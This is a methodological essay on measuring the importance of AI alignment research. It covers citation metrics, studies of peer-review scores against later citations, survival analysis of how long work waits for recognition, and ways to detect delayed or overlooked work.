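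In their view, an ideal work with n citations has a tree whose depth and breadth both equal the square root of n, rounded up. With nine citations, that means three chains of three papers. If none of the nine papers cited another, the tree would have a breadth of 9 and a depth of 1. A work that many authors mention once in an introduction would tend to produce this wide, shallow tree, while one that started several lines of research would be closer to the ideal.

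Mohapatra and colleagues measured how far each tree was from the ideal and found that this distance identified award-winning papers better than raw citation counts did. They chose the 40 award winners by hand, so another selection might give a different result. Trees also tended to get closer to the ideal as citations increased, so the measure isn't independent of citations. It also assumes that good work spreads in a particular pattern, but an alignment paper that settled a question could have great value without starting any long chains.

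Researchers can also count only citations to work that influenced the citing paper. In *Crystal*, Collison, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) gave a language model the sentences in which a paper cites its references and asked it to rank all the references together by impact on the paper. They ran each list three times in random order, since models can favour items in certain positions, and took the majority result. On 1,783 citations that people had labelled, their best model agreed with the labels 78.6 percent of the time. An earlier method that judged each citation separately agreed 66.7 percent of the time, and always answering "not influential" would have scored 67.1 percent.

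They then applied the method to about 46,400 citations of papers from the 1996 and 2000 meetings of ACL, a leading language-processing conference, and reported that the results agreed closely with the conference's test-of-time awards. This comparison includes few winners because it covers only two years of one conference. The model's training data may also have contained information about which papers became famous, which could have raised its ratings of their citations.

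All three models that Collison and colleagues tested often missed influential references when the citing paper mentioned them briefly or in a group. These errors matter for alignment too, because an author might take their whole research question from an old forum post but mention the post only once, in a list of earlier discussions.

Kumar and colleagues also used an older dataset in which authors, rather than committees, had picked out the references that significantly influenced their own papers. Raw citation counts agreed with the authors' choices 71 percent of the time, and the new measure 80 percent. Authors know better than anyone what they used, though they may be reluctant to admit that a famous reference didn't influence their work. A similar survey of alignment authors would be inexpensive and could include posts and conversations that never appear in a reference list.

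### Reviewers' scores and later citations

Papers usually have few citations when conference reviewers score them, so citation counts can't influence the scores much. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) compares scores from NeurIPS 2014 with citations about seven years later. Cortes and Lawrence had chaired the conference's programme and kept the data, including the scores of rejected papers.

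| Papers | Score | Correlation with later citations |
|---|---|---|
| 414 accepted | Quality | 0.05 |
| 414 accepted | Potential impact | 0.16 |
| 414 accepted | Reviewer's confidence | 0.25 |
| 680 rejected | Quality | 0.22 |

The quality score largely decided acceptance, but among accepted papers it had no detectable relation to later citations. Reviewers' confidence in their own assessments predicted citations best. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers feel more confident about clearly written papers, which other researchers also find easier to use and cite. If so, a confusing paper with a good idea is at a disadvantage with both reviewers and readers.

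Cortes and Lawrence concluded that reviewers were good at identifying weak papers but poor at identifying strong ones. Part of the difference may come from selection, because nearly all accepted papers had high scores, and a narrow range of scores lowers any correlation. The results for rejected papers are also incomplete, because Cortes and Lawrence could trace only 680 of 1,264, and the missing ones probably had few citations. Rejection didn't rule out success, since the most-cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

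Some of the weakness comes from disagreement between reviewers. Two independent committees assessed 166 of the submissions, and each would have accepted only about half of the papers the other chose. After adjusting for strict and lenient reviewers, about half the variation in quality scores came from opinions that other reviewers did not share.

Disagreement between the two committees limits how closely citations can correlate with either committee's scores. Their scores for potential impact had a correlation of 0.27. Under standard assumptions, no outside measure could correlate with one committee's scores at more than the square root of 0.27, or about 0.52. The observed correlation of 0.16 should therefore be compared with 0.52 rather than 1, though it is still low.

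### The case for and against citations

Citations have some advantages as a rough signal of importance. Each one comes from a researcher writing about something related, and a large count combines the choices of many people who mostly did not consult each other. Award committees and survey panels have far fewer members. Citations are also available years earlier and cover papers that no committee will consider. In the sample by Kumar and colleagues, citations separated award winners from ordinary papers fairly well, even across fields with very different citation habits.

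Most of the objections concern other factors that raise citation counts. Audience size matters a great deal, as the fourfold difference in citations between award winners in vision and language processing shows. Kumar and colleagues note that surveys, software toolkits and datasets also attract disproportionately many citations. In alignment, a benchmark that every laboratory runs could collect far more citations than the paper that explained why the problem should be measured.

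Authors also copy references from each other, so 500 citations may represent far fewer than 500 separate decisions that a work was useful. Many keep citing the usual paper out of habit, and some cite strategically, for example to please a likely reviewer or to promote their own earlier work. Riedel and Deibel warn that citations measure discussion at best, and their warning applies even if everyone cites honestly.

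A high citation count also doesn't mean that anyone has checked the result. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten alignment papers and found that none referred to an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of the central claim. Navaie concludes that independent verification can't be common in the field.

The evidence for this is thin. With no cases among ten papers, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true share runs from 0 to 27.8 percent, and Navaie coded all the papers alone. The method also misses the usual kind of replication, which is published after the original paper and so can't be cited in it. A larger study of at least 30 papers, with a second coder, is under way. The pilot still gives reason to treat importance judgements carefully, since judges may call a result important when nobody outside the original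 team has confirmed it.

### A test for alignment research

A researcher could start with papers and forum posts from 2016 to 2019, which have had at least six years to prove useful or not. The researcher should rank papers and posts separately by citations, comparing each work only with others published in the same year.

The researcher also has to decide which citations to count. Counting only those from a work's first three years tests whether a funder could have predicted its importance, which is the test a funder deciding now needs. Studies of award winners mostly use current totals, which test whether citations agree with judges who have the same hindsight.

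The judges should not see citation counts, karma or awards. They will still have some idea of a work's popularity, because they need to know its later history to judge what it led to. The researcher can partly address this by having judges guess each work's citation rank after rating it. If their ratings follow their guesses even when the guesses are wrong, reputation is probably influencing them. The researcher can also report separate results for works that a judge had never heard of.

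Judges should answer at least two questions about each work: how much it changed what other researchers did, and how much it helped make AI safer. No one should rate their own work or a colleague's. Two panels, with members who disagree about matters such as RLHF, should rate every work independently to measure how far informed people agree.

Suppose a study covers 200 papers, 50 from each of four years. A panel judges 20 of them important, and the researcher takes the five most-cited papers from each year, which also makes 20. Nine papers are on both lists.

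| | Judged important | Not judged important | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most cited | 9 | 11 | 20 |
| Other papers | 11 | 169 | 180 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

Precision is the share of the most-cited papers that the panel judged important, which is 9 of 20, or 45 percent. Recall, the share of the important papers that were among the most cited, is also 45 percent, but only because both lists have 20 papers. The base rate is 10 percent, so 20 papers chosen at random would include about two important ones. The most-cited list therefore included 4.5 times as many important papers as expected by chance, but missed 11 of the 20.

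Precision and recall are more informative here than overall accuracy. The citation ranking put 178 of the 200 papers (89 percent) in the right group, but labeling every paper unimportant would be 90 percent accurate without identifying any of the important ones.

A longer list would include more important papers but take longer to read. If the researcher took the 40 most-cited papers and 13 of them were important, recall would rise to 65 percent and precision would fall to 32.5 percent. A funder able to review 40 projects might prefer the longer list, while a teacher who needs a short reading list might not.

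How good 45 percent is depends on the second panel. If it also chooses 20 papers and agrees with the first panel on only ten, one group of experts predicts the other's choices with 50 percent precision, and citations do nearly as well as the experts. If the panels agree on 18, citations are a poor substitute for asking experts. The sample is also small. For 9 out of 20, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 26 to 66 percent, which is too wide to reliably distinguish a good signal from a mediocre one.

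A funder relying on citations would have missed the 11 important papers with few citations. Reading them might show whether they came from outsiders, were published where few researchers would see them, or were hard to follow. The 11 highly cited papers that the panel passed over are also worth reading. Some may present a useful tool but no new idea, and the panel may have overlooked the importance of others.

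A larger study would give more precise results, but judges can't read thousands of papers carefully. They can read a sample, as long as it includes enough papers with few citations and the researcher weights the results. Suppose that, from a set of 2,000 papers, judges read 100 of the 200 most cited and 100 of the other 1,800, and find 40 important papers in the first sample and five in the second.

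The 40 important papers sampled from the most cited group represent about 80 papers, and the five sampled from the rest represent about 90. Citations therefore found about 80 of 170 important papers, a recall of 47 percent. Without this weighting, recall would appear to be 40 of 45, or 89 percent. The weighted estimate is still uncertain, because five important papers in a sample of 100 are consistent with anywhere from about 39 to 201 in the larger group, which puts recall between 28 and 67 percent. To narrow that range, judges would have to spend most of their time on papers that hardly anyone has cited.

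## How to estimate how long valuable work waits

A funder who relies on citations and misses half the important papers will want to know how long such papers usually take to become well known. If most valuable alignment work gains recognition within three years, the funder can wait for the citations. If it takes ten years, a programme that renews grants based on citation counts will have dropped many good projects by then. The delay is hard to estimate because some of the papers that would most affect the estimate have not yet been recognised.

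### When the wait starts and ends

The wait is the time from a work's first public version until it reaches a chosen level of recognition. One reasonable choice is to end the wait in the first year the work ranks in the top tenth by citations among alignment works of the same age. Comparing works of the same age removes much of the effect of the field's growth, but only a tenth of a year's works can rank that high at once. If a fifth of the works from 2018 were valuable, at least half of those would be outside the top tenth at any given time, even if everyone in the field had read them.

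The estimate also depends on whether the ranking uses total citations or those from a single year. Suppose a paper needs 60 citations in total to reach the top tenth, and it gets none before year 6 and 15 every year from then on. It reaches the top tenth in year 9, three years after researchers began to cite it heavily. A ranking by each year's new citations would probably date its recognition to year 6 or 7. Single-year counts are noisier, so a study that uses them could require a paper to stay in the top tenth for two years in a row.

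A paper's wait for recognition should be counted from when recognition becomes possible. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) measures how long Wikipedia editors take to correct citations of retracted papers. It starts counting only once a paper has been both cited on Wikipedia and retracted, because before then the editors have nothing to correct. For the same reason, the wait for Wiener's 1960 article to be recognized within alignment starts around 2015.

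### Papers that are still waiting

Suppose a researcher follows ten valuable papers. Four reach the mark, after 2, 3, 5 and 7 years. The other six have not reached it by the researcher's last check, when they are 3, 4, 4, 6, 8 and 8 years old.

The four recognised papers waited 4.25 years on average. This understates the typical wait because it excludes the six papers not yet recognised, which are more likely to be slow ones. The problem is worse in a young field. With data through 2025, a paper from 2021 can contribute a wait of at most four years, however long such papers usually take. Including the six papers at their current ages raises the average to 5 years, which is still too low because each will wait longer than its current age.

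The six papers are right-censored, meaning that observation ended before the event did. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive, and they handle it with survival analysis. The Kaplan–Meier estimate, the most common method, uses each paper for as long as the researcher observed it. As *Survival Analysis Part I* explains, it multiplies the chances of getting through each successive interval without the event:

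S(tⱼ) = S(tⱼ₋₁) × (1 − dⱼ/nⱼ).

Here S(tⱼ) is the estimated share of papers still waiting after year tⱼ, nⱼ is the number waiting and under observation just before that year's recognitions, and dⱼ is the number recognized that year. S starts at 1. By convention, a paper last observed at age 3 still counts as waiting in year 3.

| Year | Papers waiting and observed | Papers recognised | Share that keeps waiting | Estimated share still waiting |
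|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 8/9 | 80% |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 64% |
| 7 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 43% |

The number of papers in the calculation falls from 9 to 5 between years 3 and 5 because one paper gained recognition in year 3 and the researcher's observations of three others ended at ages 3, 4 and 4. Those three drop out without counting as successes or failures, as does the paper last seen at age 6, which drops out before year 7.

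The median wait is the time by which half the papers have gained recognition. The estimated share still waiting is 64 percent after year 5 and 43 percent after year 7, so the median is 7 years. The median for the four recognised papers alone is 4 years. An average can't be calculated for all ten papers, because the estimate ends with 43 percent still waiting and their eventual waits are unknown.

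Ten papers are far too few for a reliable answer. The 95 percent confidence interval for the share still unrecognised after year 7 runs from about 7 to 76 percent. If the paper recognised in year 7 had still been unrecognised at year 8, the estimate would have stayed at 64 percent and the study would have had no median to report. A study without a median can instead report the share recognised by year 5, which needs less data.

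Nane's *Time to First Citation Estimation in the Presence of Additional Information* applied survival analysis to 1,202,371 publications from 2000, measuring the months until each was first cited by someone other than its authors. About 63 percent had such a citation by the end of 2013, so an average of their waiting times would have left out nearly 450,000 publications. The hazard rate, which is the rate of first citations among publications that still have none, rose for 24 months, fell steeply until about month 50, and then stayed low and fairly level.

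A low rate can still add up over several years. *Assessing the varying level of impact measurement accuracy* (2018) tracked 6,041 Italian biology publications from 2001. A third had no citations by the end of 2003, but about a third of those were cited in the next five years. Getting one citation is much easier than reaching the top tenth, so we can't use these figures to estimate how long valuable alignment work waits.

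The Kaplan–Meier estimate assumes that papers whose observation ended early had the same prospects as papers of the same age that the researcher kept following. *Pitfalls and perils of survival analysis under incorrect assumptions* warns that the estimate can be biased if this is false. In alignment, the papers with short histories are the recent ones, which came out in a much larger field than the papers from 2017. The estimated wait will be too long for recent papers if they gain recognition faster, and too short if newer papers crowd them out. A researcher can check by drawing separate curves for papers from 2016 to 2018 and from 2020 to 2022 and comparing them over the ages that both groups have reached.

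### Looking for work that is still waiting

No statistical method can make up for valuable papers missing from the sample. *Paper-Patent Citation Linkages as Early Signs for Predicting Delayed Recognized Knowledge* (2019) compares delayed and instant recognition among *Science* and *Nature* papers from 1975 to 2005, but includes only the roughly 20,000 with at least 200 citations. This sample is reasonable for testing whether patent citations are an early sign of delayed recognition. It can't show how long valuable papers wait, because it excludes most of those still waiting when the data ended in 2015.

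The missing papers can change the estimate substantially. Suppose the researcher in the earlier example found all the recognised papers, but found the six unrecognised ones by reading a random fifth of the little-cited papers. Each of the six then represents about five papers, so there are about 34 valuable papers instead of ten. Repeating the calculation with these weights gives 81 percent still waiting after year 7, instead of 43 percent, and the median wait can no longer be estimated.

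The most direct way to find such papers is to ask experts to read a random sample of little-cited work. The experts shouldn't see citation counts, authors' names or where a paper appeared. The sample should also include some better-known papers from the same years, so the experts don't assume every paper is a failure. If they rate the better-known papers no higher than the rest, either citations are a poor guide or the experts can't tell good work from bad, and a second panel can help show which. Experts often disagree, as the two NeurIPS committees did, so one expert's enthusiasm isn't enough to call a paper valuable.

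Hindsight is a problem even for careful experts. An idea from 2017 may look obvious now because someone else made it famous in 2021. It therefore helps to ask both whether a paper would have been useful when it appeared and whether it still contains anything researchers could use. Even if the experts read 100 papers and find nothing valuable, up to 3.6 percent of the little-cited papers could still be valuable at the usual 95 percent confidence level, or about 145 out of 4,000.

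Researchers can use a text search to look for ideas that later authors rediscovered without citing the earlier work. They start with an influential paper, describe its central idea in plain words, and search older texts for close matches that the paper doesn't cite. Software that compares the meaning of passages may do better than a keyword search, though it also returns texts that discuss the same topic without containing the idea. Two readers should therefore compare each promising match with the influential paper.

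It's best to test the search on known cases first. It should find Zermelo's 1929 paper from a description of the Bradley–Terry model, and the paper by Romans that a colleague happened to remember from a description of Polchinski's 1995 result. If it finds 12 of 20 known pairs, it probably misses more than 40% of the unknown ones, because known pairs are likely easier to spot. Each match also gives two waits, one for the idea and one for the earlier document. If a 2014 post contained an idea that became famous through a 2021 paper, the idea waited seven years, but the post itself may still be unrecognized.

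### Old works that a field suddenly cites

*Detecting the historical roots of research fields by reference publication year spectroscopy* (Marx, Bornmann and colleagues, 2013) introduced a way to find old works that a field has started to cite. The method extracts every reference from the field's papers, counts the references by the year the cited work was published, and compares each year's count with the median for the five years centred on it. A count far above the median is usually due to one or two heavily cited works.

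For example, suppose alignment papers contain 6, 5, 40, 7 and 8 references to works from 1958 to 1962. The median is 7, so the count for 1960 is 33 above it, and checking the references would probably show that Wiener's article accounts for the difference. An extra 33 references to works from 2016 would not stand out, because alignment papers cite so many works from that year. The method is therefore best at finding work from before the field existed. To see when the field took up an old work, a researcher can analyse the references of papers from 2018, 2021 and 2024 separately and look for a peak that appears only in the later ones.

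Marx and colleagues tested the method on 23,443 publications that mention graphene. The clearest peaks led to work on graphite oxide by Benjamin Brodie (1859 and 1860), Ludwig Staudenmaier (1898), and William Hummers and Richard Offeman (1958), and to Wallace's 1947 theoretical paper. A 2010 history of graphene research by Daniel Dreyer and colleagues cites all of these and only two other works from before 1960. The method's results agree well with that history, although some graphene researchers may have copied the old references from it.

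A keyword search for "graphene" would have missed these works, which are about graphite or graphite oxide. But the peaks don't show what role the works played. Marx and colleagues say that Wallace's predictions "obviously stimulated" the making of graphene. Yet the 2004 papers that announced it cite nothing from before 1981, and its discoverers discussed the history only three years later. They may have known Wallace's work and lacked the space to cite it, or added it afterwards as background. Marx and colleagues acknowledge their method can't distinguish a real rediscovery from a history that authors put together later.

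In *Revolutions in science*, Bornmann, Haunschild and Marx (2022) cite three studies in which experts largely picked the same works as the method. The studies covered nursing informatics, a treatment for narrowed arteries and the use of bibliometrics in medicine. They tested whether the method finds works that experts already know. A work that nobody cites produces no peak, so the method can help to date past recognition but can't find papers that are still waiting to be recognized.

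Bornmann and colleagues also describe a version for topics that are hard to define with keywords. They chose seven well-known climate-modelling papers by Syukuro Manabe and Klaus Hasselmann, who shared half of the 2021 Nobel Prize in Physics, and analysed the references of the 4,340 publications that cite at least one of the seven. After they removed those seven papers from the results, Manabe was the most frequent author among the remaining cited works. Hasselmann wasn't in the top five, apparently because his most relevant papers were among those removed. An alignment study could start with papers such as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, but it would find only old works known to people who cite those papers.

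### How divided communities delay recognition

Researchers hear about papers from colleagues, at conferences and in the reference lists of other papers. If two communities share few of these sources, a result well known in one can be unknown in the other, and different vocabulary makes it harder to find by searching. In the graphene data, physicists began citing Wallace more often immediately after 2004, but citations to the older chemistry papers didn't rise until two years later, when chemists took up the subject.

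Research can take longer to reach inventors than other researchers. In *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (2018), the median paper's citations from other papers peaked after four years, and its citations from patents peaked after eight. About 79 percent of papers peaked later in patents, typically by six years. Patents take years to prepare and examine, so part of this gap would exist even if inventors read every paper on the day it appeared.

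Alignment research has a well-known division between people who work on AI safety and those who work on AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often the two groups write papers together. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept the 6,442 that contained safety or ethics keywords and that a language model classified as relevant. Of these, 2,874 had only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords, and 609 both. They scored each author by combining the scores of that author's papers.

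They then examined the 4,564 authors with at least two of the papers, counting any two who had written a paper together as tied. They found that 83.1 percent of ties were within safety or within ethics, which they interpret as collaboration between people who work exclusively on one side. That can't be quite right, because co-authors share at least one paper, so someone with only safety keywords can't have a co-author with only ethics keywords. The ties between the two sides must therefore involve some of the 2,328 authors with mixed records, whom Roytburg and Miller presumably assigned to one side.

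Shared papers also give co-authors similar scores, which raises the percentage even if people choose collaborators without regard to field. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling labels among authors, but the shuffling doesn't remove this effect. The division is probably real, but 83.1 percent may overstate it.

Authors with many collaborators provide most of the connections between safety and ethics. The best-connected 1 percent, about 46 people, were on 58.0 percent of the shortest co-author chains between the two fields. The figure was 52.9 percent when the subject labels were shuffled, so nearly all of this dependence arises because a few people connect most of the network, whatever their subject. The share of pairs that could reach each other was clearer evidence of separation. Chains of five ties or fewer connected 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5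 percent when the labels were shuffled, but they connected only 15.0 percent of pairs within ethics.

These co-authorship findings don't measure delay, because people who never write together may still read each other's papers as soon as they come out. Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship over citations because they considered citations a noisier sign of engagement. The study also leaves out preprints, forum posts and the 78 percent of authors who had only one paper in the set.

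To measure the delay, a researcher could record when each paper was first cited by its own side and when it was first cited by the other, treating papers the other side hasn't cited as right-censored. A longer wait for the other side's citation wouldn't be enough to blame the division, since many safety papers are of little use to ethics researchers. The comparison would be fairer for topics that both sides study. Roytburg and Miller give the example of making models understandable, which safety researchers usually call interpretability and ethics researchers call transparency. If ethics researchers take much longer to cite a safety paper on this topic than an equally relevant ethics paper, the division is a likely cause.

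### Telling the explanations apart

Different causes can produce the same citation curve. Hummers and Offeman's 1958 recipe for graphite oxide is second on a list of sleeping beauties in Nature, with a beauty coefficient of 10,769 and an awakening in 2007. Graphene may have made the recipe useful, or researchers may have cited it mainly as history. The rapid growth of graphene research would have raised its citations in either case. Reading the methods sections of the citing papers would show how many used the recipe.

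*Influence Flowers of Academic Entities* (Shin, Soen and colleagues, 2019) describes a tool that breaks down a work's citations by topic, author, institution or venue and can compare different periods. It can help when new citations seem to come from another community.

A decline in citations can also mean that a work succeeded. Marx and colleagues describe two ways this happens, using terms from the sociologist Robert Merton. In "obliteration by incorporation", an idea becomes so familiar that people stop citing its source. In the "palimpsestic syndrome", people credit the idea to a more recent author who cited the original.

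| Pattern | Competing explanations | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Late rise after a new technology | The technology made the work useful; the field grew; authors added the work later as history | Read whether the citing papers use the work, and see whether its share of the field's citations rose |
| Rise from another community | The community found a new use for the work; the community grew; a popular paper or a shared author spread the reference | Count each community's citations against its own size, and trace how the first few citing authors found the work |
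| Rediscovery without citation | The later authors never saw the work; they learned the idea indirectly; they knew the work and left it out; the ideas only sound alike | Have two readers compare the texts, look for papers that connect them, and ask the later authors |
| Early peak and fall | Interest was a passing fashion; someone refuted the work; the idea became common knowledge; a later source took over its citations | Search for the idea in papers that don't cite the work, read later citations for criticism, and see what those authors cite instead |
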